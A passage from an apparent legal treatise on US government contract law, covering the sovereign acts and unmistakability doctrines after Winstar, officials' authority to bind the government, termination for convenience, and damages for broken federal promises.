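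Joshua Schwartz had named the two general positions in a 1996 article, which *Centrality of U.S. Military Procurement* cites. "Congruence" holds that the same law should govern public and private contracts, and "exceptionalism" that the government needs rules of its own. GW Law lists Schwartz's article on the decision as *Assembling Winstar: Triumph of the Ideal of Congruence in Government Contracts Law?* The question mark is justified, because four justices began from the law of private contracts and the other five from a presumption in the government's favour.

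Even Burch accepts that parties could bargain around either presumption if they both knew which one applied. If a contract's silence meant no compensation, a buyer could ask for a compensation clause or lower its bid, and if it meant compensation, an agency could write a disclaimer, as the thrift regulators had done in at least one other merger.

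## How have courts applied the two doctrines since 1996?

Because the justices split in *Winstar*, lower courts had to choose which of them to follow. The Federal Circuit made most of these choices. It also hears appeals from the boards of contract appeals, which are executive branch tribunals where a contractor can challenge an agency's decision instead of suing. On sovereign acts, the Federal Circuit has followed Souter. On unmistakability, it first relied on the five justices who disagreed with him. It later held that neither doctrine protects the government when a law singles out the government's own contracts.

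### A levy on old customers

A group of utilities set up Yankee Atomic in 1954 to generate nuclear power. From 1963 the company paid the government to enrich its uranium by separating out the isotopes a reactor can use. In the late 1980s Congress realized that cleaning up the government's enrichment plants might cost more than $20 billion over 40 years. A 1992 law created a clean-up fund that was to receive $480 million a year for 15 years. Utilities would contribute up to $150 million a year, in proportion to the enrichment they had used, and taxpayers would contribute the rest.

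Yankee Atomic had closed its reactor eight months before the law passed. It paid about $3 million over three years, then sued to get the money back. It argued that its contracts had fixed the price of enrichment and that the government was raising that price after both sides had performed. The Court of Federal Claims agreed, but the Federal Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, in *Yankee Atomic Electric Company v. United States* (1997).

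The majority asked whether Congress had acted to collect more money on old contracts or to deal with a public problem, and decided by looking at who had to pay. If a utility had bought enrichment from the government and resold it, the buyer owed the share for it and the seller did not, even if the buyer had never contracted with the government. Because the levy fell on whoever had used the plants' output, the majority classed it as a public and general act.

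The judges then had to decide whether the unmistakability doctrine applied. Five justices in *Winstar* had thought its application did not depend on the type of contract. The majority in this case added that Justice Souter would have applied it too, because returning the levy would amount to a tax rebate. The company's 1971 contract, which the judges treated as typical, capped the charge for enrichment at $30 a unit. They did not think this cap unmistakably ruled out a later levy for cleanup.

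Judge Mayer, dissenting, thought that the seller in a fixed-price contract takes the risk of unexpected costs such as the clean-up. He also pointed out that, by the government's own account, 85 percent of the levy fell on utilities that had bought directly from the government. This is a serious objection, because Souter had refused to call a law general if a substantial part of its impact fell on the government's own contracts, and 85 percent is substantial on any ordinary meaning of the word. The majority's best answer is that the government had already delivered everything it owed, so the law did not release it from an unkept promise. But the majority mainly relied on Congress's purpose, which Souter had thought judges would find hard to measure.

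### A tax change aimed at thrift deals

The Centex group took over four failing Texas thrifts in December 1988, attracted partly by a generous tax rule. Suppose a failing thrift holds loans with a tax value of $100 million, and the buyer can sell them for only $60 million. FSLIC, the thrift insurer, pays the buyer the missing $40 million tax-free. The buyer can still deduct a $40 million loss from its other income, saving $13.6 million at a 34 percent tax rate. Officials had described this double benefit to bidders in writing, and Centex agreed to share half of its tax savings with FSLIC.

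In 1990 the official in charge of the thrift clean-up told senators that ending the deduction would save billions, though he doubted that the government could end it after the deals it had made. A Treasury memorandum that year concluded that taxpayers would probably win if the government simply denied them the deduction and went to court. Treasury asked Congress to change the law instead. In 1993 Congress passed the Guarini amendment, which abolished the deduction for these deals, retroactive to March 1991.

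In *Centex Corporation v. United States* (2005), a unanimous Federal Circuit panel upheld an award of slightly more than $28 million, although the contract did not guarantee the deduction at issue. The trial judge had relied on the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which forbids each party to a contract to destroy the gains that the other reasonably expected.

The government had invoked the unmistakability doctrine, arguing that taxation is a uniquely sovereign power, that any taxpayer should expect tax law to change, and that Souter had listed tax rebates among the claims that must satisfy the doctrine. The judges answered that Souter had meant general taxes. They gave the example of a shipbuilder that sells the government an aircraft carrier for a fixed price. If Congress later decided the price was too high, refusing to pay part of it would break the contract, and so would a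 "windfall profits" tax on that one ship.

The Federal Circuit held that a law taking back the benefits of particular government contracts is not an exercise of sovereign power, so neither doctrine applies to it. That holding went further than Justice Souter had needed to go in Winstar. Centex and Yankee Atomic made economically similar claims, both seeking money that tax legislation had cost them. Centex won because the amendment covered almost nobody except the government's contracting partners.

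Under this approach, the first question in a sovereign acts case, whether the act was general, also decides whether the unmistakability doctrine applies. The unmistakability doctrine therefore adds fairly little, because the government can't use it to defend a targeted law and can usually rely on the sovereign acts doctrine as well to defend a general one. It matters most in cases like Yankee Atomic's, where the government has performed and then uses a general law to take something back.

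Other claimants have won in the same way. The Court of Federal Claims found that the Guarini amendment had also broken the contract of First Nationwide, another thrift buyer, according to the Federal Circuit's *First Nationwide Bank v. United States* (2005). In 2007 the Federal Circuit overturned a judgment against City Line, an owner of low-income housing, because the trial judge had wrongly excused the government under the sovereign acts doctrine. Congress had abolished such owners' contractual right to pay off their mortgages early, and the appeals court described the law as aimed at the contract rights themselves.

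### An order that stops one contractor

Conner Bros. was building a headquarters for an Army Ranger regiment at Fort Benning, Georgia, at the time of the September 11, 2001 terrorist attacks. The regiment's commander ordered everyone not essential to its mission out of the Ranger compound. Other contractors returned to the rest of the base on September 17, but Conner could not resume work until October 21. The Rangers were leaving for Afghanistan in small groups to avoid notice, and the commander worried that construction crews in the compound would see them go.

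The Army gave Conner more time to finish but refused to pay $137,744 for 35 days of delay. Conner argued that an order that shut out one contractor could not be public and general. The guards had made exceptions for a Coca-Cola vendor and cable television workers, which gave the argument some support.

In *Conner Bros. Construction Company, Inc. v. Geren* (2008), the Federal Circuit ruled against Conner and explained how it read *Winstar*. It acknowledged that Souter's opinion had lacked a majority but treated it as setting out the core principles. The judges thought his opinion probably came closest to the Supreme Court's position, because the dissenters would have protected the government more and Scalia's group less.

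The judges asked whether the order's effect on the contract was incidental to a broader aim, not how many contractors it had stopped. The order would also have kept out journalists and ordinary civilians, and the guards had broken it by admitting the vendor and the cable workers. The judges also found that the government had not gained financially as a customer. The Rangers did benefit from using one of Conner's unfinished buildings to prepare, but neither unhappiness with the price nor a loss of interest in the headquarters had led the Army to shut the site. By contrast, the government had gone back on a timber contract and on oil leases in two earlier cases because it had changed its mind about them. The Federal Circuit called these "change of heart" cases.

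The judges added a comparison that resembles Judge Nott's reasoning. If a private company had hired Conner to build just outside the fort, and the Army had closed the area, Conner could not have billed its customer for the delay. This gives the parity reading only limited support, because a private customer would not have ordered the closure, and Conner's loss came from a security decision that benefited the whole country. The court accepted that the issue was whether one contractor or the taxpayers should pay, and said the answer depends on whether the act was general, no matter how good the reason for it was.

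In an earlier case, the courts accepted an order that named a single water district as a sovereign act. Nearly forty years after the government built a water project for the Casitas district in California, federal officials told the district to build a passage for an endangered trout. The trial judge reasoned that the United States, as a party to the contract, gained no economic advantage from the order.

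Contract appeals boards have applied the same approach to ordinary security rules. *Surfin' CDA* (2025), a digest of recent decisions by the law firm Arnold & Porter, summarizes a 2024 case involving GEMS, a company constructing buildings on a military installation. The installation replaced its access system and required more notice for passes, which raised the company's costs. GEMS argued that the change affected only contractors. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, the tribunal for most military contracts, found that the rules as written applied to all visitors and ruled for the government.

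That result makes sense for base security, which the government would tighten with or without a building contract. Relying on a rule's wording, as the board did, is less reassuring as a general method, because an agency can easily write a rule for "all visitors" when it knows that nearly all of them are contractors. Souter had warned of the same problem with laws. The test still works if judges also ask what the government gained, as the board did.

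### Could the government still have performed?

The other half of Souter's version of the defence, impossibility, can defeat the government even when the law in question covers a whole region.

In 1983 the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs many western dams, signed contracts with two California water districts. It agreed to make up to 155,000 acre-feet of water a year available from the New Melones reservoir, with a guaranteed minimum that rose over time. (An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.) The districts spent millions on systems to carry the water. In 1992 Congress ordered the Bureau to dedicate 800,000 acre-feet a year from the network of federal dams in California's Central Valley to fish and wildlife. In 1999 the Bureau had to make at least 122,700 acre-feet available to the districts but delivered about 64,900. In 2004 the minimum was 126,200 and it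 delivered about 15,100, though by then the districts had cut their requests because they did not expect to get the water.

In *Stockton East Water District v. United States* (2009), the Federal Circuit ruled two to one against the government for 1999 to 2004. Like Souter, the judges asked first whether the government's act was general and then whether it made performance impossible. The districts argued that the Bureau could have taken water for the fish from other reservoirs. The Federal Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the government had not proved impossibility.

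The majority also held that the Bureau had not acted generally. Even if the 1992 law was general, the Bureau itself had decided to take the water from these two districts, and no one else was harmed. This part of the reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Conner*, which the same court had decided nine months earlier. The Bureau was trying to protect fish, so the fact that its decision hurt only two customers should not have been decisive. The finding on impossibility is a better basis for the result.

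Judge Gajarsa dissented in 2009 and again in 2011, when the Federal Circuit issued an order on rehearing in *Stockton East Water District v. United States*. In the second dissent, he complained of a "myriad of errors" in the first decision but noted that the government had not asked the court to correct them and had only wanted a chance to prove more facts.

In another water dispute, *Klamath Irrigation District v. United States* (2007), the Court of Federal Claims treated the Endangered Species Act as a sovereign act and ruled against irrigators who had gone without water in a drought. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in 2011 because the second step still required the government to prove that it could not have performed the contracts.

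Conner argued on appeal that the government had accepted the risk of a shutdown by promising in the contract that the site would be "unoccupied and vacant" during construction. The argument might have succeeded, but the judges refused to consider it because Conner had not made it before the board.

GEMS, the builder on the military base, did argue that the new access rules had not made its contract impossible to perform. The Arnold & Porter digest reports that the board rejected this too, holding that it was enough for the government's act to obstruct performance. That seems to contradict *Stockton East*, but the two cases may differ in whose performance was in question. In *Stockton East*, the Bureau had failed to deliver water it had promised, and impossibility is an excuse for a party that breaks its own promise. GEMS was complaining that its own work had become more expensive, as Deming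 and the surveyors had in 1865, and the government needs less of an excuse for that if it never promised to keep the contractor's costs down.

### Clauses about new rules

The water districts also won because of the wording of the Bureau's contracts. A clause excused the Bureau from liability for shortages due to drought or other causes "beyond the control of the United States". The government argued that it had no control over a change in the law. The Federal Circuit disagreed because Congress is part of the United States, so a change in federal law or policy is within the government's control. The districts recovered nothing for 1994 and 1995 because the court deferred to the trial judge's finding that drought had caused the shortage in those years.

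In a 1995 case about the same network of dams, a different appeals court had ruled for the government under a broader clause, which excused shortages from "errors in operation, drought, or any other causes". Legal Planet's *Federal Circuit rules for water contractors* (2009) criticized the Federal Circuit's decision but expected it to have little direct effect on other contracts, because the outcome depended so much on the clause's wording.

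The government had also argued that every such contract is subject to later changes in federal law, even if the contract does not mention them. The court replied that a promise one side can cancel by changing its own rules may be no promise at all. It saw no sign that either party had understood the contracts that way, and the shortage clause would have been pointless if the government could always avoid its obligations without it. The court did not ask whether the districts had an unmistakable promise about later laws. It read the contracts much as it would read one between two companies, which is close to Breyer's approach in *Winstar*.

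In 2024, the Armed Services Board decided a pandemic case on the terms of the contract. Chugach Federal Solutions ran services for the Air Force at three remote sites in the Pacific. When Covid-19 broke out, the Air Force made Chugach's employees quarantine for 14 days before they entered, and Chugach asked the government to cover the cost. The Air Force called the quarantine a sovereign act. According to Arnold & Porter, the board did not need to decide how general the quarantine was, because it held that the parties had already put the risk of a quarantine on the government. Their contract required Chugach to obey the installations' health and safety rules, and provided for a price adjustment if new directions changed the work.

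Courts do not always decide the sovereign acts question in such disputes. In the Federal Circuit's *Garco Construction, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2017), a subcontractor on a housing project at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could not bring in workers with criminal records after the base tightened its access rules. The board had held that the commander's 2007 memorandum on access was a sovereign act. The Federal Circuit majority ruled for the government because the contract required the builder to follow the base's access policy. The dissenting judge objected that the majority had never applied the doctrine the board relied on.

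The same distinction should decide most claims over the tariffs of 2025. Suppose a company agrees to build a warehouse for an agency at a fixed price, and a new 25 percent duty then adds $50,000 to the cost of its imported steel. Because the duty covers every importer, the company, like Deming, has to absorb the cost unless its contract provides otherwise. Many fixed-price federal contracts contain a standard tax clause that raises the price when a new federal duty takes effect after the contract date, provided the contractor had not already allowed for the duty in its price. A company with that clause can rely on it instead of arguing about sovereign acts.

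The sovereign acts doctrine is of little help to agencies that cancelled individual contracts and grants in 2025 and 2026, because cancelling a particular contract is far from a general act. Those disputes mostly concern termination clauses and which court can hear the case.

### Supreme Court decisions on other grounds

The Supreme Court could have resolved the split in *Winstar* in any of three later cases about broken federal commitments. The government lost all three, but the justices did not need either doctrine to decide them.

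In *Mobil Oil*, which concerned the North Carolina leases, the companies had agreed to obey existing law and certain kinds of future regulation. The government had promised to approve an exploration plan within 30 days if it met the existing requirements. The 1990 Act then prevented approval for at least 13 months, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. The justices concluded that the companies' agreement did not cover a new statute of that kind, so the government broke its promise when it followed the Act. The lower court had excused the government because North Carolina's own objection would have stopped the drilling anyway, but the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning.

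*Mobil Oil*, like *Stockton East*, is therefore a case about contract language. A clause making the leases subject to all future laws would have given the government a much stronger defence, but few companies would have paid much for leases on those terms.

The Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Franconia Associates v. United States* (2002) concerned owners of low-income housing who had borrowed from the government. Their loans allowed them to free their buildings from federal restrictions by prepaying. A 1987 law limited prepayment, and the owners sued years later. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* presented the questions before the Court as being about when the owners' claims had arisen. The government argued that the six-year limit for suing began when the law passed, so the owners were too late.

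Justice Ginsburg wrote that the law was a repudiation, an announcement that the government would not perform in future. The breach came only when an owner offered to prepay and the government refused. An owner refused in 1999 could therefore sue until 2005, whereas under the government's theory the claim would have expired in the mid-1990s. According to the syllabus of the Supreme Court opinion, once the United States waives its immunity and does business with its citizens, it does so much as a party that never had immunity. This principle favours treating public and private contracts alike, but it does not settle when a general law excuses the government.

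In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), health insurers sued under the Tucker Act to enforce a statute rather than a contract. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 provided that the government "shall pay" insurers part of their losses on plans sold through the new insurance exchanges in their first three years. Congress's later spending bills barred the use of certain funds for these payments, leaving the insurers more than $12 billion short.

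The Supreme Court ruled for the insurers by eight votes to one. Justice Sotomayor held that the 2010 law had created a debt, that the spending clauses had withheld one source of money without cancelling the debt, and that the Tucker Act allowed the insurers to sue. The ruling resembles *Lynch* in separating a debt from the means of paying it. But Congress can more easily end a statutory debt for the future, because it can repeal the statute. The insurers had already sold their plans and suffered their losses when Congress withheld the money.

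## Who can bind the United States, and what exits do its contracts contain?

The health insurers in *Maine Community* had a statute that promised them money. Many people who rely on the government have only an official's word, and a court will first ask whether the official had the power to bind the government. If not, there is no contract to breach, and the sovereign acts and unmistakability doctrines don't apply. Even a valid contract may contain a clause that lets the government get out of it.

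### The wheat in Bonneville County

In March 1945 the Merrills, who farmed in Idaho, applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government-owned company inside the Department of Agriculture. They told the Corporation's local agent, a county committee, that they had sown 400 of those acres with winter wheat and were reseeding them. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. The Corporation accepted the application, which did not mention the reseeding, and in July drought destroyed most of the crop. The Corporation refused to pay because a regulation it had published in February excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter wheat land.

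An Idaho jury awarded the Merrills their loss on all 460 acres, and the state's highest court agreed because an agent's knowledge would have bound a private insurer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 5–4, in *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that the Merrills reasonably believed they had insurance and could have collected from a private company. But he wrote that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government "takes the risk" that the official is exceeding his authority, even if the official doesn't know the limits of that authority. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of its rules, gave the Merrills legal notice of the exclusion.

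Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the Federal Register. He wrote that a farmer who did would never need crop insurance, because he would have no time to plant crops.

Frankfurter reasoned that Congress sets the conditions for spending public money, and here it had allowed an agency to write the rules. If a local committee's mistake could bind the Treasury, the committee could in effect rewrite those rules. Jackson's objection is strongest for people like the Merrills, who had no lawyer and dealt with the only agent available to them. The same rule applies to an oil company, for which the objection is weaker.

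Only actual authority binds the United States, meaning power that a statute, a regulation or a valid delegation gave to the official. Apparent authority can also bind a private company, so a company that lets a sales manager act as though she may sign contracts usually has to honour the ones she signs.

### Free health care for life

In the era of the Second World War and the Korean War, military recruiters, on their superiors' instructions, told recruits that if they served for twenty years, they and their dependents would get free medical care for life. William Schism and Robert Reinlie, who took up Air Force appointments in 1951 and 1953, served long enough to qualify. For decades military hospitals treated retirees free when there was room. By 1995 the hospitals had much less room, and a new health programme gave retirees over 65 the lowest priority. The two men bought Medicare cover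 for civilian doctors, at about $45 a month, and sued to get the money back.

The government conceded that recruiters had made the promise in good faith and that the men had relied on it. A three-judge panel ruled for the retirees in 2001, but the full Federal Circuit reversed by nine votes to four in *Schism v. United States* (2002).

The majority first reasoned that statutes, rather than contracts, govern military pay and benefits. It treated lifetime care as a kind of pension, which Congress could withdraw at any time under *Lynch*.

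The judges then assumed a contract was possible and asked who could have made it. The retirees relied on an old statute that lets the head of a department make rules for running it. The majority accepted that letting retirees use spare hospital beds might count as running a department. A right to care even when no bed was free was different, because it could oblige the Air Force to hire staff or pay civilian doctors. The Air Force's 1951 regulation offered retirees only limited care, at the hospital commander's discretion. The promise would therefore have been void even if the Secretary of the Air Force had ordered the recruiters to make it. The majority added that the President could not have made it either, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

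Congress can ratify an unauthorised promise, and it had paid for military hospitals every year. But the majority held that an appropriation must plainly show a purpose to ratify, and the spending laws the retirees cited didn't mention retirees' care. Chief Judge Haldane Mayer, dissenting, called it "pure sophistry" to suggest that Congress had spent billions on military medicine without knowing what officials were promising. He added that Congress had set military pay lower because of the value of that care.

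Mayer's point about pay is hard to answer on grounds of fairness, because it means the men had paid for the promise through lower wages. The majority did not claim that the outcome was fair, and it hoped Congress would compensate the retirees. Congress had already made them eligible for insurance from 2002 onward but had not repaid them for the years since 1995.

### Authority to give up a governing power

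General words in a statute can give an official actual authority. In *Winstar*, Justice Souter relied on an ordinary power to make contracts as one source of that authority. But when a contract gives up a power to govern, the express delegation doctrine requires a statute that expressly allows the official to give it up.

In the 1908 case behind the doctrine, a telephone company argued that Los Angeles had agreed not to lower the company's rates. California had given the city power to set telephone charges, but the Supreme Court held that this did not include the power to give up rate-setting by contract.

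In the timber example, an official with ordinary power to lease land can grant the company the right to cut trees. If the same official writes that no later limit on logging will apply to the company, the clause is clear enough to satisfy the unmistakability doctrine, but it still fails unless a statute clearly authorizes the official to make that kind of promise.

The extra requirement makes sense because Congress gives agencies general contracting power so that they can buy, sell and lease. Thousands of officials hold some version of that power, and few people would expect it to include exempting a company from future Acts of Congress.

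The *Schism* majority reasoned in a similar way without naming the doctrine. Congress had legislated on military health care for over a century, so the judges would not infer that it had silently let recruiters promise more. They contrasted this silence with a law that expressly authorised the Interior Secretary to contract with California over water projects.

### A settlement that bound only one side

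Large contractors with good lawyers also lose cases over whether an official had authority to bind the government. Pratt & Whitney makes aircraft engines for airlines and for the military. Under Pratt's cost-plus contracts, the government reimburses the company's costs, including a share of its overhead. Some of Pratt's suppliers on the airline side pay it a sum, known as Drag, towards the cost of running that business. If overhead is $100 million, Drag is $10 million and the government's share is 40 percent, the government pays $36 million if Pratt first subtracts Drag and $40 million if it doesn't.

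After years of litigation over the accounting, Pratt and the government made a deal in June 2006. Pratt would count the cost of its suppliers' parts, which tended to lower the government's share of overhead, and the government would stop requiring Pratt to subtract Drag. In 2013 a new contracting officer decided that the Drag agreement was invalid and that Pratt's accounting broke the rules in other ways. The officer calculated that Pratt owed $210,968,414.

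The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals upheld the 2006 agreement as an ordinary contract, but the Federal Circuit disagreed in *Secretary of Defense v. Pratt & Whitney* (2025). According to the agreement, the officer was acting under a procurement regulation on advance agreements about costs. That regulation requires such an agreement to state how long it lasts and requires the parties to incorporate it into the contracts it affects. Neither requirement was met. Because the officer's authority came from the regulation, it did not extend to signing an agreement that departed from it. The agency head or a delegate could have approved a departure, but nothing showed that either had. The judges acknowledged a strong public interest in enforcing settlements, but a settlement is a contract, and the official who makes it must have the authority to do so.

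Pratt may still win the argument about Drag on other grounds, which the judges sent back to the Board. But the judges doubted that Pratt could charge the government for costs its suppliers had already repaid.

In *Settlement Agreements*, Workmaster and Harwood object that the government can now go back on terms it agreed to while the contractor stays bound. They write as contractors' lawyers, but the complaint is fair on these facts. The defects were omissions that the government's own officer could have corrected quickly, and the government raised them only after the agreement had been in use for years. Requiring a stated duration keeps an official from committing every successor indefinitely, but that doesn't mean the contractor should bear all the consequences of the official's omission.

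### Promises of money that Congress has not provided

An official with authority to sign a contract may still have no authority to promise the money. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal employees to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before Congress appropriates it, unless a law authorises them to. Congress generally appropriates money for a year at a time, so the Act makes it hard for officials to promise payments far into the future. Promises with no ceiling are even harder to make, because nobody can show that they fit within a limited appropriation.

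The majority in *Schism* used the Act as a reason to read the recruiters' authority narrowly, though it did not rest its decision on the Act. It also cited a 1996 Supreme Court case brought by makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the American military used in Vietnam. The companies argued that the government had implicitly agreed to indemnify them, meaning to cover what they owed to other people. The Supreme Court refused to find such an agreement, because Congress and the agencies had set rules for when contracting officers may promise an indemnity, and those rules would be pointless if courts could infer a promise that didn't follow them.

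Someone whose contract is void for lack of authority will not win a judgment for the Judgment Fund to pay.

Congress can pass a statute that lets an agency promise money before it is appropriated, as it did for nuclear power. In 1954 it opened the industry to private companies, but they held back because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let the Atomic Energy Commission agree to indemnify its contractors for up to $500 million per nuclear accident. The Act lets the agency make these agreements before Congress appropriates the money and exempts them from the Anti-Deficiency Act.

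One of those indemnities is still in dispute more than sixty years later. Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St. Louis, had refined uranium for the government since 1942. In August 1962 it signed an agreement that protected the company and anyone else who became liable for harm from material produced under its contract. Under the agreement, the government's obligations would continue after the contract ended.

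In 1966 the Commission sold about 117,000 tons of leftover radioactive material to a private company, whose lender soon foreclosed on the material. Cotter bought a large part of it in 1967 and moved most of that to its plant in Colorado. Some went to a landfill near St. Louis. In 2012 more than 500 people sued Mallinckrodt, Cotter and others over illnesses and deaths that they blamed on contamination. Cotter settled, and in 2022 it asked the government for almost $15 million.

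The trial judge dismissed the claim because Cotter had never worked under Mallinckrodt's contract and had handled the material later. The Federal Circuit revived it in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States* (2025). The Act extends the indemnity to "any other person who may be liable", and the judges reasoned that radioactive material stays dangerous long after a contract ends. They also noted that in 1962 Congress limited the cover for most accidents abroad to people working on government contracts or projects, but set no such limit for accidents at home. Cotter could sue both under the statute and as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone who did not sign a contract but whom its parties intended to benefit.

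The ruling let the suit proceed but awarded Cotter no money. The government asked the Supreme Court to intervene and warned in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) of a windfall of up to $16.6 billion for each nuclear incident caused by private wrongdoers. That is far above the $500 million cap in Mallinckrodt's agreement, so the figure concerns other possible cases more than this one. The Court declined to hear the appeal in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026).

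The nuclear indemnity and the promise of lifetime medical care were both decades old when their holders sued, and both could cost far more than anyone had set aside. In *Schism* the government denied that it had ever made a binding promise, but Congress had authorised the nuclear indemnity in advance, so in Cotter's case the government had to argue about how many people it covered.

### Ending a contract for convenience

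Even a promise that is authorized by statute, properly signed and funded can be weak if the contract lets the government withdraw. Most federal purchasing contracts contain a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government end the contract when that suits it, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. In 1963 the Court of Claims read such a clause into a housing contract that lacked one, because the procurement regulations required one.

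Under the usual clause for a fixed-price contract, the contractor recovers what it has spent, a reasonable profit on the work it has done, and the cost of winding up, but not the profit it would have made on the remaining work.

Suppose a company agrees to build a warehouse for $10 million at an expected cost of $9 million. After the company has spent $3 million, the agency ends the contract under its termination-for-convenience clause. Leaving aside winding-up costs, the company receives $3 million and perhaps $333,000 in profit. If the agency had broken the contract instead, the company could have claimed the $3 million and its whole $1 million profit. The clause saves the government about $667,000, and would save far more on a contract with a large profit still to come.

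A clause that lets the government cancel a contract and pay only for work in progress is reasonable for purchases, since an agency may stop needing a warehouse, but it would have ruined the thrift deals. Glendale took on Broward's debts on the first day and was to receive its accounting treatment over forty years, so such a clause would have protected almost nothing of value to it.

A court will not enforce a termination if the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion. A contractor who proves either can claim damages for breach, which may include lost profits. Bad faith is very hard to prove. In older decisions, courts presumed that officials act honestly and required "well-nigh irrefragable proof" (proof that is almost impossible to refute) that the officials specifically intended to injure the contractor.

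The largest recent test of that limit involves the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran civilian foreign aid. Between February 12 and April 24, 2025, the agency issued notices ending the contracts of individuals who worked for it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Danziger v. United States*. Their termination clause was much less generous than the usual one. Their pay stopped when the notice period ended, and they could then claim only unused vacation leave and the cost of travelling home and shipping their baggage.

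Andrea Danziger, a humanitarian assistance officer, and others sued. The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the agency had paid what the clause required and that nobody had accused the contracting officers who signed the notices of wanting to hurt the plaintiffs. It distinguished a political decision to close an agency from an officer's decision to end a particular contract.

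On April 10, 2026, Judge David Tapp of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, who had dismissed Cotter's claim in 2023, refused to dismiss a bad-faith claim in *Danziger v. United States*. The plaintiffs had quoted public statements, including Elon Musk's that USAID was "a criminal organization" and that it was "[t]ime for it to die", and Tapp wrote that such statements might be enough to show bad faith. In a footnote, he rejected any suggestion that misconduct becomes immune when a contracting officer acts on orders from above.

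Because this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, Judge Tapp had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true and ask only whether their claim was plausible. He did not find that anyone had acted in bad faith, and he left that question for later. In May 2026 the plaintiffs won permission to sue on behalf of more than 1,000 contractors, according to Mealey's *Class Of More Than 1,000 USAID Contract Workers Certified In Suit* (2026).

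The plaintiffs still have a difficult case to prove, because the statements attack the agency, while the older decisions require an intent to injure the contractor. Hostility towards an employer doesn't necessarily extend to the people who work there, though Musk's critics would say that it plainly did. Abuse of discretion may be easier to prove, since it doesn't depend on malice. If the courts accept the government's distinction between closing an agency and ending a contract, an administration could shut down any programme staffed in this way and owe only the limited sums in the termination clause.

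Another contractor, Sand Point Services, got past the same stage that week. A judge allowed it to argue that the Army Corps of Engineers had ended part of a $33 million barracks renovation out of animus, and that the Corps's failure to follow proper procedure showed its stated reason was a pretext (Bloomberg Government, *Sand Point Can Claim Animus Caused Army Corps Order Termination*, 2026).

### Writing a promise that lasts

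The timber company's best clause was a promise to pay $40 for each tree that a later Act of Congress stops it from cutting. The company needs five things to rely on that clause for twenty years.

- **A statute.** Congress should authorise the Forest Service to compensate leaseholders for later changes in the law, in those words. A general power to lease land might be enough, but it would give the government an argument.
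- **An authorised signatory.** The company should ask for the official's written delegation, check that it covers a lease of this size, and check the agency's own regulations for anything the document must contain. Pratt & Whitney lost its agreement over a missing duration and a failure to incorporate it into its contracts.
- **A source of money.** The most the government could owe is $400,000 a year, or $8 million over the lease. Congress could appropriate that sum in advance, or let the agency sign before any appropriation, as it did for nuclear indemnities. Once a law authorises the debt, a later Congress that merely withholds the funds doesn't cancel it, as the health insurers showed.
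- **A clause on legal change.** The lease should say that the government pays if the law changes, and how much. It should also avoid phrases such as "subject to applicable law as amended".
- **No free exit.** The lease should contain no termination for convenience clause, or one that charges the government the same $40 a tree for leaving. The statute behind the lease should not reserve Congress's right to amend it either, as the Social Security Act did in *Bowen*.

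## What can the holder of a broken government promise recover?

The timber company's best clause set a price of $40 a tree, so a court would only have to count the trees. The thrifts had no such clause, so after *Winstar* each still had to prove what losing its goodwill had cost.

Proving losses took a long time. Five years after the Supreme Court's ruling, only 15 of about 120 cases had finished, nine by dismissal and six by settlement, according to Murphy's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* (2001). The Department of Justice's *FY 2011 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2010) reported that thrifts and their investors had sought $30 billion in 122 suits, 12 of which were still open in early 2010. The government paid the last active claimant in December 2015, 26 years after FIRREA.

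By then Congress had provided $2.3 billion for the judgments and settlements, according to the FDIC, or about 8 cents for each dollar claimed. The total may be somewhat higher, because that figure counts only money appropriated to one fund. The $30 billion claimed is a poor measure of what the thrifts lost, since lawyers have a strong incentive to start with a high claim.

Government lawyers concluded in *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* that the money should come from the FSLIC Resolution Fund, which had taken over the old insurer's debts. It did not come from the Judgment Fund, which pays only when no other source is available. In 1999 Congress appropriated whatever sums the FSLIC Resolution Fund would need to make the payments. That fund also paid the Justice Department about $150 million between 2003 and 2009 to fight the suits.

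### Three ways to count a loss

A court can measure the loss from a broken contract in three ways. Suppose the timber company pays the government $2 million for its lease and spends another $1 million on a logging road that has no other use. Congress bans logging there before the company cuts any trees, and a court decides that the government must pay damages.

Expectation damages cover what the company would have received under the lease, reliance damages cover what it spent because of the promise, and restitution returns what it gave the government. The table shows all three for a lease that would have brought in $8 million after wages and other running costs, and for one that would have brought in only $1 million because timber prices fell.

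| | Lease would have brought in $8 million | Lease would have brought in $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $8 million | $1 million |
| Reliance | $3 million | $1 million |
| Restitution | $2 million | $2 million |

In the second case the company would have lost $2 million of its $3 million even without the ban, so a court would subtract the $2 million from its reliance damages if the government could prove that loss. Restitution doesn't depend on whether the bargain was good. That helped the oil companies in *Mobil Oil*, which got their $156 million back even though they might never have received permission to drill.

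Most claimants want expectation damages, which are usually the largest award, but they have to prove the profits they would have made if the government had kept its promise. Judges allow some imprecision in the amount but are stricter about whether the claimant would have made a profit at all and whether the breach prevented it.

### Glendale's two awards

The Court of Federal Claims used Glendale's suit to test theories of damages that many other thrifts were relying on. The trial took more than 150 days over fourteen months. The judge rejected Glendale's claim for lost profits as too speculative, partly because two of its officers had made conflicting statements about what the thrift would have done. The government argued that the conflicting statements were fraud, and a statute would have forfeited the whole claim if they were. The judge thought hindsight had probably affected the officers'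 accounts instead.

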